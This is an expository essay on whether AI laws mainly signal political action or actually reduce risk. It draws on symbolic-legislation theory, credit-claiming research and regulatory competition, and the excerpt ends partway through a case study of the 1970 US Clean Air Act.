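# When AI regulation signals action instead of reducing risk

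## What it means for a law to signal

The number of state AI laws in the United States rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). Politicians get credit for such laws as soon as they sign them, but whether the laws reduce harm becomes clear only years later, if at all. That delay feeds a suspicion scholars have long held about other fields, especially environmental law, that some laws exist mainly to show that somebody acted. These laws are usually called symbolic legislation, meaning laws that benefit their makers politically but, by design, have little effect on the problem they name.

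Suppose two states each pass an Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, with similar signing ceremonies. One act provides forty inspectors, the power to demand company records, and substantial fines. The other leaves enforcement to an attorney general who gets no new staff and has no way to learn which firms use the systems it covers. Someone watching the evening news would struggle to tell the two apart. Two years later the difference is plain, but it's still unclear why the second state provided so little enforcement. Its governor may have wanted only the ceremony, lost a budget fight, or believed in good faith that the attorney general could manage without new staff.

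### Reassurance and pretence

The modern idea goes back to the American political scientist Murray Edelman. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, Edelman (1960) objected to his colleagues' habit of explaining one group's success by the "apathy" of its opponents. Nobody can observe apathy, because it is a state of mind, but we can observe quiescence, which means that people have stopped pressing their demands. They may have given up, or they may be satisfied. Edelman thought two quite different things could satisfy them: resources, meaning goods or freedom to act, and symbols that a threat to them is under control.

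Edelman's book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) carried the argument further. Small organised groups have precise information and want something tangible, while the large unorganised public has vague information and responds to reassurance. An antitrust or banking law can therefore reassure the public and, by doing so, let the organised groups take more than they could have without it. Edelman also claimed that the provisions that matter least for who gets what receive the most publicity, which can be checked against newspapers and statute books. The economist Arnold Kling, who quotes these passages in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010), applied them to the new American agency for consumer finance and expected banks to do better under it than before. One reader asked why the banks were fighting the agency if it was only a symbol. Industry resistance is decent evidence that a law has some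 substance, although, as another reader hinted, an industry can also pretend to fight.

In Edelman's account, the public wants safety but gets a symbol of it. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield was interested in people who want the symbol itself. His *Class Politics and Status Politics*, an extract from his 1963 book on Prohibition, *Symbolic Crusade*, distinguishes struggles over material interests from struggles between groups with different cultures. On this reading, abstainers won public recognition of their way of life when alcohol became illegal, whether or not the drinking stopped. Prohibition also closed breweries and sent bootleggers to prison, which is a good reason not to sort laws too quickly into symbolic and real ones.

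German legal scholars have defined the concept more narrowly. In *Symbolische Gesetzgebung* (2003), Führ asks whether constitutional law has any counterpart to the criminal offence of fraud. His main target is sham legislation, which he distinguishes from merely bad legislation. The makers of a sham law claim at enactment that it will work, although they could see that it will not. In *Symbolic Legislation, Efficacy, Effectiveness and Legislative Error* (2025), Fernández Blanco likewise warns that it is imprecise to equate symbolic laws with laws that people disobey or that miss their goals. Many drivers break speed limits, for example, but few people think parliaments pass them for show.

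The most usable definition of a symbolic law comes from Newig (2003), in *Symbolische Umweltgesetzgebung*, a study of three German environmental rules, including a 1995 law on summer smog. Newig places a law on two separate scales, both based on what lawmakers could expect when they passed it rather than on what happened afterwards. The first is the expected effect on the problem, which depends on whether the provisions fit the stated goal and could achieve it, whether officials can enforce them, and whether people are likely to obey. The second is the expected political benefit, such as relief from public pressure to act. A symbolic law is low on effect and high on political benefit. A law can also be high on both, so political benefit alone doesn't make a law symbolic. Newig used documents and also interviewed politicians and ministry officials, because statutes contain little evidence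 of what lawmakers expected.

Some laws do not claim to be effective, so it is wrong to call them shams. In *Jak powstają symboliczne ustawy?*, a study of two Polish cases, Bielska-Brodziak and Suska observe that legislators use symbolic provisions for hidden political ends, but also openly to shape attitudes. Führ gives the example of the environmental protection clause in Germany's constitution. Nobody could reasonably expect a constitutional principle to cut emissions by itself, so the clause deceived nobody. Most national AI strategies and parliamentary resolutions also belong in this category.

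North Carolina's framework for the state's own use of AI is a borderline case of signaling. It directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but as Gaikwad and colleagues point out, it also states that it creates no enforceable right. A resident who never receives a notice therefore cannot use the framework to enforce the agencies' duty. The drafters were not deceptive, since the text discloses this limit, but someone who reads only the headlines could still think residents can enforce the duty.

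### Credit and positions

The political payoff takes two main forms, credit claiming and position taking. The standard definitions come from Mayhew's *Congress* (1974), a book about members of the US Congress. A politician claims credit by acting so that someone who matters politically believes the politician is personally responsible for getting the government to do something that person wants. Position taking is "the public enunciation of a judgmental statement" on anything likely to interest political actors. The statement can be a vote, a speech or a newsletter.

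Politicians can claim credit most easily for small, local things. A congressman may well get credit for a dam in his district, even one he had nothing to do with. If he says he is responsible for the highway programme, hardly anyone will believe him, because hundreds of other members worked on it and voters can't easily check. A member who takes a position doesn't have to convince voters that he caused a result, because, as Mayhew writes, "the position itself is the political commodity." One House member told an interviewer that his sponsorship of a bill was not getting through to people at home, so he stopped mentioning it and stressed his support for the bill instead.

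On a large, technical subject like AI, most legislators vote for a law to take a position. They get what they wanted once the vote is public, and a well-staffed enforcement office three years later gives them nothing more. *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena* (Highton and Rocca, 2005) starts from Mayhew's remark that politicians are often rewarded for their positions rather than for the effects of their policies.

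The audience for these signals is narrower than the whole electorate. Mayhew noted that an interest group or a major newspaper has the resources to follow who did what in committee, and Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness* that only about 1 to 5 per cent of constituents follow their members online or subscribe to their newsletters. Signalling can benefit leaders even without elections. Wang describes governance reform in China as a kind of performance by which leaders signal competence and commitment to citizens.

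### Five tests

The motives behind a law are much harder to see than its contents or what happened after it passed. Anyone can look up the answers to the following five questions about a law.

1. Are the duties binding and specific? One reads the operative clauses and largely ignores the title and the preamble. Germany's federal law on industrial emissions names the protection of people and the environment as its purpose, yet Führ finds later provisions in it that favour the operators of industrial plants. The useful details are who must do what, above which threshold, and whether the wording is "must" or "should". Gaikwad and colleagues record for each provision whether it is in effect, enacted but not yet applicable, advisory, proposed or absent, and whether it gives a right to the affected person or only a task to an agency. A transparency duty, which obliges a firm to publish or report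 something without obliging it to meet a safety standard, can pass this test. It is then a binding duty to publish, and no more than that.

2. Who enforces the law, with what staff, budget and penalties? The sources are the budget, the agency's headcount and the penalty clause, read next to the revenue of the firms concerned. Together with expertise, information and legal powers these make up enforcement capacity. Penna and Geels (2015), in a passage on firms that the blog post *Symbolic responses* reproduces, note that substantive action often costs money, equipment and personnel, and governments are no different. Steinebach (2020), in *Instrument choice, implementation structures, and the effectiveness of environmental policies*, complains that researchers have often studied the design of a policy and its implementation in isolation from one another. A strict rule in the hands of an empty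 office may achieve less than a modest rule in the hands of a full one.

3. Can the authority find out about a breach? Germany's Federal Constitutional Court once had to rule on the taxation of interest income, a case that Führ discusses at length. Whether savers paid the tax depended largely on whether they chose to declare the interest, since the tax offices lacked the tools to check. The court found that this violated equal treatment, because honest savers bore a burden that others escaped, and held that self-declaration needs verification alongside it. Much AI regulation has the same weak spot. A firm that screens job applicants with software looks from outside like a firm that does not, and a rejected applicant cannot complain about a system she has never heard of. The things to look for are registers, inspection powers, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers.

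4. Did the government keep the dates? A statute usually sets a day on which duties begin, and often further deadlines for an agency to write detailed rules. One compares these with the official record, including any later act that moved the date. A review of public records that Gaikwad and colleagues cite could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements in the United States. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so the true share could be higher. But a requirement whose fulfilment nobody outside can confirm is in poor shape in any case.

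5. Did behaviour or harm measurably change? This calls for figures from before the law and ideally from a comparable place without it, because harms rise and fall for all sorts of reasons. Familiar harms, those that people already see and recognise, such as fraud, discrimination or fake sexual images, at least leave complaints and court cases behind. Catastrophic harm, a rare or so far unseen event with mass casualties or very large damage, leaves no such trail. A year without a catastrophe says almost nothing about the law. There one has to settle for changes in what firms do, for instance whether they test a model before release or hold one back.

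When a law is signed, people can tell at least roughly what duties it imposes, how much funding it has and how violations would be detected. Questions about its dates and effects take years to answer. Early judgements therefore rest on the law's design and budget, and people who call it a triumph or a fraud in its first month are mostly guessing.

### Weak for other reasons

A law that fails all five tests is weak, but that does not show that anybody meant it as a signal. Another of Kling's readers complained on the same Econlib page that whatever one does not believe in turns out to be "just a symbol, how convenient." The complaint is fair, because calling a law a signal is only an insult unless the explanation rules something out. It therefore helps to write down what evidence we would expect from each cause of weakness.

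| Cause of a weak law | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Lobbying | Strong early drafts, weaker later ones, amendments that match an industry's requests |
| Lack of money | A squeeze on many programmes at once, and an agency that asks for funds and does not get them |
| Court challenge | An order or ruling that stops an authority which was ready to act |
| Ignorance of a new technology | Definitions that miss the systems that matter, and amendments once the gap is known |
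| Honest error | A faulty threshold or procedure that sponsors defended with real estimates and later try to fix |
| Signalling | No enforcement money at enactment although other new laws get some, a sharp fall in politicians' attention once the law is passed while the problem persists, and little interest in repairing known faults |

In practice the rows overlap. Lobbying is the hardest to separate from signalling because, in Edelman's account, both are part of one bargain in which the public receives the statute and organised groups receive its exceptions. The money test can also mislead, because American legislatures commonly create a programme in one bill and fund it in another. A lack of funding at enactment therefore means little until the next budget is out. Attention to almost any subject fades after a vote, so better evidence of signalling is a sudden drop in attention at the signing,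 when the harm has not changed.

Ignorance deserves more weight as an explanation for ineffective laws on AI than for ineffective laws on smoke or sewage. Kaminski shows in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have converged on risk regulation, an approach from other fields that largely relies on assessing and reducing risks in advance instead of compensating injured people afterwards. It works best when harms can be quantified and poorly when they can't. It also tends to be built on the assumption that the technology will be adopted and needs fixing, and the regulated industry can capture efforts to make it more responsive. Lawmakers who sincerely want to prevent discrimination can therefore choose this approach and end up with impact assessments that don't prevent it. Their law would closely resemble symbolic legislation, even though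 they meant it to work.

The German interest-tax ruling offers a way to judge a law without determining lawmakers' motives. As Führ reports it, the court did not treat ordinary enforcement failures as a breach, because they happen everywhere. The defect had to be attributable to the legislature, which had chosen or accepted a design that worked against the duty the law imposed. If the defect becomes obvious only later, the legislature must repair it within a reasonable time. For the study of signalling, what lawmakers do after someone has shown them the fault is probably better evidence than anything they said when they passed the law. Even then, a single verdict on a legislature's motive will always be a simplification, because some members wanted a law that worked and others wanted publicity.

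### The case for signals

A law that signals can arguably be worthwhile in itself, because stating a norm is one of the things a legislature can do. Prospect's *Symbolic laws* describes a British bill against incitement to religious hatred that the government drafted on the assumption that prosecutors would use it rarely, if ever. The bill signalled to the Muslim minority, whose representatives had lobbied hard for it, that the government took their concerns seriously. That recognition was a large part of what the lobbyists had asked for, although one may still dislike the bill as criminal law, since a seldom-used offence can make people nervous about what they may say. The British government also has a legal duty to report on significant environmental legislation around the world, and Pontin, Stokes and colleagues, in *Government Reporting on Significant Developments in Environmental Legislation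 around the World*, consider laws that are significant for their symbolism as well as, or instead of, their enforceable content.

A signal can also change what firms do before any official acts. When a law is signed, a company does not know how strictly it will be enforced, and if compliance takes two years to build, the company may have to start before it finds out. The best related evidence concerns symbolic commitments made by firms themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, used data on American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to study when a symbolic commitment to self-regulate leads to better compliance. Plants followed through more often where regulators watched them closely. This only partly supports the early-compliance argument, because those commitments depended on enforcement that already existed. A new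 AI law with no authority behind it lacks such enforcement, and firms will presumably notice.

Reassurance may have some value too. Langlois (2009), in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, describes the legal scholar Amitai Aviram's idea of bias arbitrage, in which someone gains privately by finding and narrowing a gap between a risk and the public's perception of it. If people fear something far too much, a politician who calms them with an inexpensive law helps them and earns a little credit. But if they fear it too little, calming them widens the gap. Experts disagree about whether the public fears AI too much or too little, and they disagree very widely about catastrophic harm, so nobody can assume that a calming law does no damage.

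Perhaps the strongest defence of a law that mainly signals is that the authority it creates can grow. A small office with a legal mandate can gather expertise and ask for more money, which gives a later government something to build on. This defence depends on what lawmakers wrote into the first version. A three-person office that can demand company records needs only a budget to become a serious regulator, while one without that power needs another act of the legislature. Gaikwad and colleagues worry about the opposite course, which they call "legitimacy before protection". Inventories and a public plan may win people's trust before anyone can challenge a decision, and that trust may then remove the pressure for the remaining protections. They present this as a risk to test, not a finding. North Carolina's roadmap gives each missing protection an owner and a date, with recommendations due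 in 2026 and 2027, so residents should learn fairly soon which course the state is on.

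## Why politicians and governments want to be first

A signal benefits its sender only if someone notices and rewards it. The best evidence comes from American legislators who announce money for their districts. These announcements are simpler than AI regulation, but voters probably follow both about equally closely.

Earlier researchers assumed that legislators win support by obtaining money for their districts. Grimmer, Messing and Westwood (2012), in *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote*, doubted this because constituents rarely know what the government spends near them and have little reason to find out. They studied legislators' announcements instead, comparing senators' press releases with a 2006 opinion survey and running experiments in which they showed people a legislator's claims to have won money. The number of announcements affected people's opinions more than the sums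 announced, so a legislator can expect more credit for announcing five small grants than one large one. Among real senators, the link between claims and approval was only marginally significant.

Simas and colleagues found a sharper contrast between experiments and real life. In their experiments, people saw randomly chosen messages from an invented legislator. Claims of credit made them more satisfied with the legislator, and more of them believed the claims than doubted them. Simas and colleagues then compared social media posts and newsletters that members of Congress sent between 2009 and 2022 with surveys of constituents. Members who claimed more credit were no more popular. The estimate used 3,814 observations, each covering one member in one two-year session, and was precise enough to rule out even a small advantage. Claiming credit probably made no difference because so few constituents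 see the messages.

Members may keep claiming credit because journalists, organised interests and other politicians notice their claims. These people can check the claims, and the members who claimed the most credit also got the most done. This fits poorly with the theory that politicians benefit from empty laws. Lobby groups know whether a bill provides for inspectors. If they are the main audience, an empty law should earn less credit than a substantive one, unless they prefer it empty, as organised interests did in Edelman's account.

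These studies measure credit in general, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that being first earns extra credit. Unlike Mayhew's congressman with the highway programme, a governor who signs the first law of its kind has few rivals for the credit, and newspapers have more reason to report that signing than the ninth state's. Politicians can also make it easier to claim to be first by changing definitions. In *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha remarks that governments can easily call themselves leaders in AI by stretching the definition of AI. A legislature can instead claim a first by defining the kind of law so narrowly that nobody else has one.

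### Relief and prevention

A law against future AI harms resembles flood protection more than a district grant, because it has costs now and, if it works, the harm never happens. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward that kind of policy. For the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they examined how the vote for the president's party in each county related to federal spending there on disaster relief and on disaster preparedness over the previous three years. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so counties that always flood or always vote Republican do not distort the result.

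When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes.

Preparedness spending had a large effect on damage, however. Healy and Malhotra estimate that 1 per cent more of it over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million, which is $7.37 for each dollar spent. They assume that flood defences lose 6 per cent of their value a year and that money could earn 4 per cent elsewhere, so the benefit shrinks by about a third in each later cycle. Adding up the later cycles gives about $15 per dollar. This is an average over the projects the government chose, and the best project it passed over would probably return somewhat less. Even so, from 1985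 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Voters ignored this bargain even when projects began and ended within one presidential term, so their indifference can't be explained only by benefits arriving after the president who paid for them has left office. The form of the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not relief that paid for shared things such as clearing debris. A safety law pays nobody directly, so on this evidence its sponsors can expect few extra votes, however strong the law is.

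Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that Healy and Malhotra measured votes without asking people what they wanted. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), 69 per cent preferred prevention and 20 per cent relief. Majorities still wanted more prevention when it meant higher taxes, and ballot measures on prevention passed as often as other measures. Gilens and his co-authors suspect that voters would reward prevention if they heard about it, and that officials say little about it because they wrongly think voters don't care. Voters may also doubt that preparedness works. In Hartmann's experiment in rural Malawi, reported in *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness*, people choosing between invented candidates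 favoured relief, apparently because of such doubts and not because they valued preparedness less.

The two American findings can be reconciled, because survey respondents learn about prevention before they give their opinion, and voters in an election campaign usually don't. Successful prevention also produces no event to report, since nobody sees the flood that a flood wall prevented. The signing of a law is one of the few times prevention makes news. If that is right, politicians get most of the credit for a preventive law on the day it is signed.

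### Rare disasters and vivid ones

The problem is worse for disasters that nobody has lived through. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) names the neglect of rare catastrophes after the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each taking too much. Societies can learn from a ruined fishery and manage the next one better, but they cannot learn that way from a catastrophe that has never happened and might leave few survivors to learn from it.

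Wiener describes three sources of neglect. The first is the unavailability heuristic: people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and here there are none. The second is mass numbing, which means that concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. The third is underdeterrence, which means that the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a firm if the damage would far exceed anything it could pay.

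The public often worries more than experts do about ordinary hazards, but Wiener argues that experts worry more about rare catastrophes. A legislator who acts on catastrophic risk is therefore responding to a small group of specialists, who may notice a weak law but have few votes. Wiener also warns that a careless precaution can create another catastrophic risk.

Concern about a familiar harm can feed on itself, as Kuran and Sunstein describe in *Availability Cascades*. Suppose a television station reports that a cloned voice tricked a pensioner out of her savings. Some viewers come to think such fraud is common because other people seem to think so. Others have doubts but keep quiet so as not to look callous. Each public expression of alarm makes the next one easier. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to start this process availability entrepreneurs, and think their campaigns sometimes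 benefit society and sometimes harm it. In either case, a legislator who responds with a bill already has a large audience.

Vivid disasters can also produce strong laws quickly. In 1937 a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than a hundred Americans, many of them children. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, a binding duty that an agency enforced. Rivalry between politicians can have a similar effect, as it did with the US Clean Air Act of 1970.

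But disasters tend to produce laws about the particular harms people saw. After the attacks of September 11, federal preparedness spending per person rose from $1.75 in the 2000 election cycle to $3.55 in the 2004 cycle. Grants to fire departments, mostly connected with terrorism, accounted for the whole increase. Without them, preparedness spending fell from $1.59 to $0.53. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that the agency had turned towards relief partly because critics of its response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had complained about slow help for victims. A first serious AI accident might well lead to a strong law, but the law would probably fit that accident better than the next one.

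### Racing up and racing down

Governments compete with one another as well as answer to voters. The theory of this competition began in 1956, when the economist Charles Tiebout described towns that attract residents through their mix of taxes and services. People move to the town that suits them, and other towns learn from its success. Competition over regulation could likewise lead governments to the best rules (a race to the top) or lead them to drop protections one by one to attract business (a race to the bottom).

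For a race to the top, Smuha argues, governments must be able to make their own rules, see how well other countries' rules work, and change course quickly. Firms must be able to move cheaply, and the harms must stay mostly inside the country that makes the rules. Smuha doubts that AI meets these conditions. Moving staff and computing infrastructure is expensive, EU law changes slowly because 27 member states have to cooperate, and a system built only for export causes harm abroad.

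The condition about information matters most for signalling. If nobody can tell how well a law works, governments cannot compete on results, and people can see only the law's date, its length and what its sponsors say about it.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Firms may apply the EU's rules everywhere because one version of a product costs less than several, and other governments may copy the rules into their own law. Bradford argues that the effect depends on a large market, regulators with the skill to make and enforce rules, a preference for strict rules, and targets that cannot escape the rules by moving. Consumers are such targets, since a company that wants European customers has to deal with them in Europe. The effect also requires that firms find it impractical to treat one market differently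 from the rest.

Smuha explains why a government might want to go first. Country A adopts new requirements for AI, and its own firms learn to meet them. Firms in country B that sell to A must meet them too, but their rivals that sell only in B do not. To remove this disadvantage, the exporters lobby B's government for similar rules. When B eventually adopts them, the firms that sell only in B have to catch up, while A's firms have already absorbed the cost.

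Smuha concludes that the "race to AI", in which governments compete to develop the technology, also brings a "race to AI regulation". The argument for regulating first is that it gives domestic firms a head start and builds trust, because customers may avoid AI systems they think nobody has checked. The model for this was the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which many countries have imitated. In 2019 the German chancellor Angela Merkel called for the next European Commission to produce something similar for AI.

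The argument has limits, some of which Smuha states. Country A needs a big, open market, which the EU has and most governments lack. Countries also copied the GDPR for mixed reasons, including easier access to European customers and, in China's case, probably protection of domestic industry. And if A never enforces its law, B's exporters have no compliance costs and so no reason to lobby. A government that wants the Brussels effect therefore has a motive to enforce its law, at least against large foreign firms, while one that mainly wants to be seen as a leader can get much of what it wants as soon as the law is adopted.

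When Smuha wrote, Japan, Canada, China, Dubai, Singapore and Australia had all published ethics guidelines or drafts of them, which were weaker signals than the EU's promise of binding law. Smuha thinks the guidelines were partly meant to signal to other countries that these governments' products deserved trust.

Going first can also mean regulating too soon. China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for synthetic media, on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neuillé (2025) recounts in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* that the rules already required labels on synthetic content but looked too narrow within months. New measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. The Chinese government's quick repair suggests that its first rules were more than an empty gesture. Smuha worries that mistakes could take longer to fix if every country copies the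 first law, because they would all share its flaws and have no alternative to learn from.

### How American states copy one another

Few American states have a market big enough to impose their rules on the world, but their laws spread too. Political scientists call this policy diffusion and usually name four causes. A legislature may learn that a law worked elsewhere, compete with a neighbour, imitate a state it admires, or give in to pressure from a higher level of government. The classic studies found that larger and richer states tended to adopt new programmes first, and that others often followed a leader in their own region. States were also more likely to start a lottery once their neighbours had one, apparently in part because residents were crossing the border to buy tickets.

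Timing helps to show whether a state is learning from another state's AI law or just imitating it. A state that copies an AI law six months after its adoption cannot have learned from its effects, because there aren't any yet. It may have learned about drafting, or about how hard the industry fights. Copying also makes it easier for lawmakers to take a position, since a sponsor can adapt another state's text in an afternoon. State lawmakers introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, according to Neuillé. Most sponsors did not get a law passed, but they could still tell voters and interest groups where they stood.

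A state that waits may have an advantage, because it can learn from the first state's troubles with definitions, deadlines and lawsuits and pass a better law. If being first had no political value, more states would probably wait.

### Competing with lighter rules

By 2025, countries seemed less likely to converge on protective rules than they had to Smuha. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) starts from the premise that governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, while companies try to influence or capture the rule-makers.

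Two opposing risks then arise. One is arbitrage, in which a firm moves an activity to wherever the rules suit it. The other is fragmentation, in which a firm must satisfy many incompatible sets of rules. Common rules would reduce both, so countries with similar interests may form clubs. But high stakes and differing interests push governments back towards regulating alone. The argument relies on historical examples from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing, so it is more useful for identifying these pressures than for predicting which will prevail. It also adds to Smuha's story of countries A and B the possibility that the exporters who lobby government B may ask for a version of the rules that suits them.

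Governments can also compete openly by promising to regulate less. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. At the Paris summit in February 2025, which the French president had renamed from a "safety" summit to an "action" summit, US vice president J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law.

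Abiri thinks the bargain fails on its own terms because it rests on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that a lead in AI lasts, but the measured gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows innovation, but Abiri points to environmental rules that pushed carmakers towards better technology. The third is that speed makes a country safer, but its adversaries soon gain the same capabilities. Abiri's second objection is the least certain for AI, because much of the research behind it concerns pollution rules. A government might also value a lead of only a few months. Abiri thinks the idea persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories, an explanation that would have been familiar to Edelman.

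Promising lighter rules is also position taking. A leader can announce the end of red tape in a field that never had much, and get credit before anyone knows whether any firm has changed its behavior. A government without an AI law may therefore be signalling as much as one with a long statute.

### What the cases can test

The incentives described above lead to expectations that the actual laws can contradict.

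If politicians get the credit for a law when it is signed, its title and headline provisions are likely to be ambitious, while its costly obligations are likely to be few, far in the future or full of exceptions. Demanding provisions that earned their sponsors no publicity would be evidence against this, as would a legislature that kept demanding provisions despite strong industry opposition.

If governments regulate to gain standing, enforcement should suffer most, because it happens after people have stopped paying attention. Under the Brussels effect, the EU should behave differently, since it has a reason to enforce against large foreign firms. If it enforces little even against them, the pursuit of standing is the more plausible motive.

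Politicians who want to be first to regulate AI would probably target the harms that get the most public attention. They would pass many early laws on fraud, discrimination and fake sexual images, and would have some reason to make them work, since victims can complain if they don't. They would pass fewer laws on catastrophic harm, and those laws would more often require only transparency, which costs less and provokes less resistance. A strict law on catastrophic risk, passed without a prior disaster, would be the clearest exception to this pattern.

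Speed is harder to interpret. A first law with more mistakes than its successors could reflect a rush for credit, but it could also reflect honest inexperience, since the first legislature has no earlier law to learn from. As with any weak law, the legislature's response to the mistakes is better evidence of its motives. A legislature that only wanted to be first has little to lose by neglecting or delaying the law.

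## The US Clean Air Act of 1970

The Clean Air Act of 1970, still the basis of American law on air pollution, came out of a contest for credit between two men who expected to run against each other for president. Most of the law had substance despite this origin, but the part on the most dangerous pollutants did very little for twenty years. The same Congress wrote all of it in the same months, under the same public pressure, so the difference probably has more to do with how the parts were designed than with what politicians wanted.

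### How the bids rose

Before 1970, the federal government largely left air pollution to the states. A 1967 act called for states to write plans for cleaning their air. Three years later, only 21 states had submitted plans and the federal government had approved none, according to *Protecting the Environment* (1981), a history by the federal Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations.

Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine, had chaired the Senate subcommittee on pollution since 1963. *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (Daniels, Follett and Davis, 2020) recounts that he had been put on the subcommittee's parent committee as punishment for quarrelling with party leaders, and reacted by asking, "What the hell do I care about air coming from Maine?" In 1969, an oil spill off Santa Barbara and a fire on the polluted Cuyahoga River in Ohio put the environment on front pages. Muskie,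 by then known as "Mr. Clean", became a likely Democratic presidential candidate for 1972.

In January 1970 President Richard Nixon promised the "most comprehensive and costly program of pollution control in America's history" (Salon, *Nixon's environmental bandwagon*, 2016). On 10 February he sent Congress a 37-point plan that included national air quality standards. It also included federal limits on emissions from factories and power plants, which Muskie had long opposed. Muskie's own bill, introduced on 4 March, was milder and would only have clarified and slightly expanded existing federal powers.

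The House of Representatives adopted Nixon's proposals but tightened them, cutting the government's deadline for setting air quality standards from six months to 30 days. In May the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's organisation published *Vanishing Air*, which called Muskie the chief architect of the "disastrous" 1967 act and suggested he give up his chairmanship.

By September Muskie's subcommittee had a far stricter bill. Cars of the 1975 model year would have to emit 90 per cent less than those of 1970, and citizens could sue over violations. Senator Robert Griffin of Michigan, the home of the car industry, asked whether the committee had held hearings on carmakers' ability to meet that date. Muskie said it had not, because the deadline was based on public health, not feasibility. If the industry could not meet it, he added, "they can come back". The Senate passed the bill unanimously,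 and negotiators from the two chambers kept nearly all of it. Nixon considered a veto because of the car limits, but Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020) reports that aides persuaded him to sign and seek amendments later. He signed the bill on 31 December, and the White House did not invite Muskie to the signing.

Legislators normally work out what is feasible and then look for a majority. In 1970 a majority already wanted strong action, and legislators had to guess how strong. The political scientist Charles O. Jones, whom the Advisory Commission quotes, called the resulting escalation "speculative augmentation". He compared the three bills and found that each was stronger than the one before on cars, factories and the plans that states had to write. On fuel standards, though, the House asked for less than Nixon had.

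### The politicians' dilemma

In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), the legal scholars Elliott, Ackerman and Millian described Nixon and Muskie as caught in a "politicians' dilemma". Daniels and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that the law was "more stringent than either of them would have preferred". The term "politicians' dilemma" adapts the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

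An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each man can propose a moderate law or a strict one, and the stricter proposal always passes. Each man privately values a moderate law at 2 points and a strict one at 0. If only one man proposes the strict law, he gains 3 points of public credit and his rival loses 3. If they make the same proposal, neither gains or loses credit. In the table, Nixon's points come first.

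| | Muskie proposes moderate | Muskie proposes strict |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon proposes moderate | 2, 2 | −3, 3 |
| Nixon proposes strict | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

If Muskie proposes a moderate law, Nixon gets 2 points for a moderate proposal and 3 for a strict one. If Muskie proposes a strict law, Nixon gets −3 for a moderate proposal and 0 for a strict one. Nixon therefore does better with a strict proposal whatever Muskie does, and the same holds for Muskie. Both propose strict laws and get 0, although each would have gotten 2 if both had proposed moderate ones.

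The result depends on credit being worth more to each man than the policy he gives up. If outbidding a moderate rival earned only 1 point, a politician would get 1 by going strict and 2 by staying moderate, so a moderate law could survive as long as each man trusted the other to stay moderate. In 1970 politicians could earn plenty of credit for acting on pollution. A poll for the White House a few months after the signing found that 79 per cent of Americans thought air and water pollution a very important problem, and that 77 per cent would close any factory that kept breaking pollution laws.

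Nixon fits the model closely. He told an aide, "Don't try to 'out-clean' Mr. Muskie", and wanted no clean-up that would hurt the economy, yet he signed a law he disliked. Muskie fits less clearly. His mild March bill suggests that pressure pushed him beyond his own preference. But Daniels and colleagues also read the surviving notes of his subcommittee's closed meetings, where he had no audience to impress. Even there, he urged that the standards consider health alone, and he expected industry to drag its feet as it had under the earlier laws. He may have concluded that the 1967 approach had failed, in which case only Nixon got a stricter law than he wanted.

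The model also omits the option of dropping out of the escalation. In 1972 a similar escalation over water pollution produced a bill that would cost $18 billion, compared with $6 billion for Nixon's proposal, and aimed to end all discharges into navigable waters by 1985. This time Nixon vetoed the bill, three weeks before a presidential election, and Congress overrode the veto.

The public could gain from the outcome of the dilemma, even though both men may have lost something they wanted. Competition for credit can leave a law's requirements with little substance, but it can also make them stricter if voters can compare the proposals. A 90 per cent cut by 1975 is easy to compare with a smaller or later one.

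### The car limits

Congress took a risk with the car limits, because carmakers did not yet have the technology to meet them. But the statute itself set a number and a date, so the duty to comply applied without any official having to impose it.

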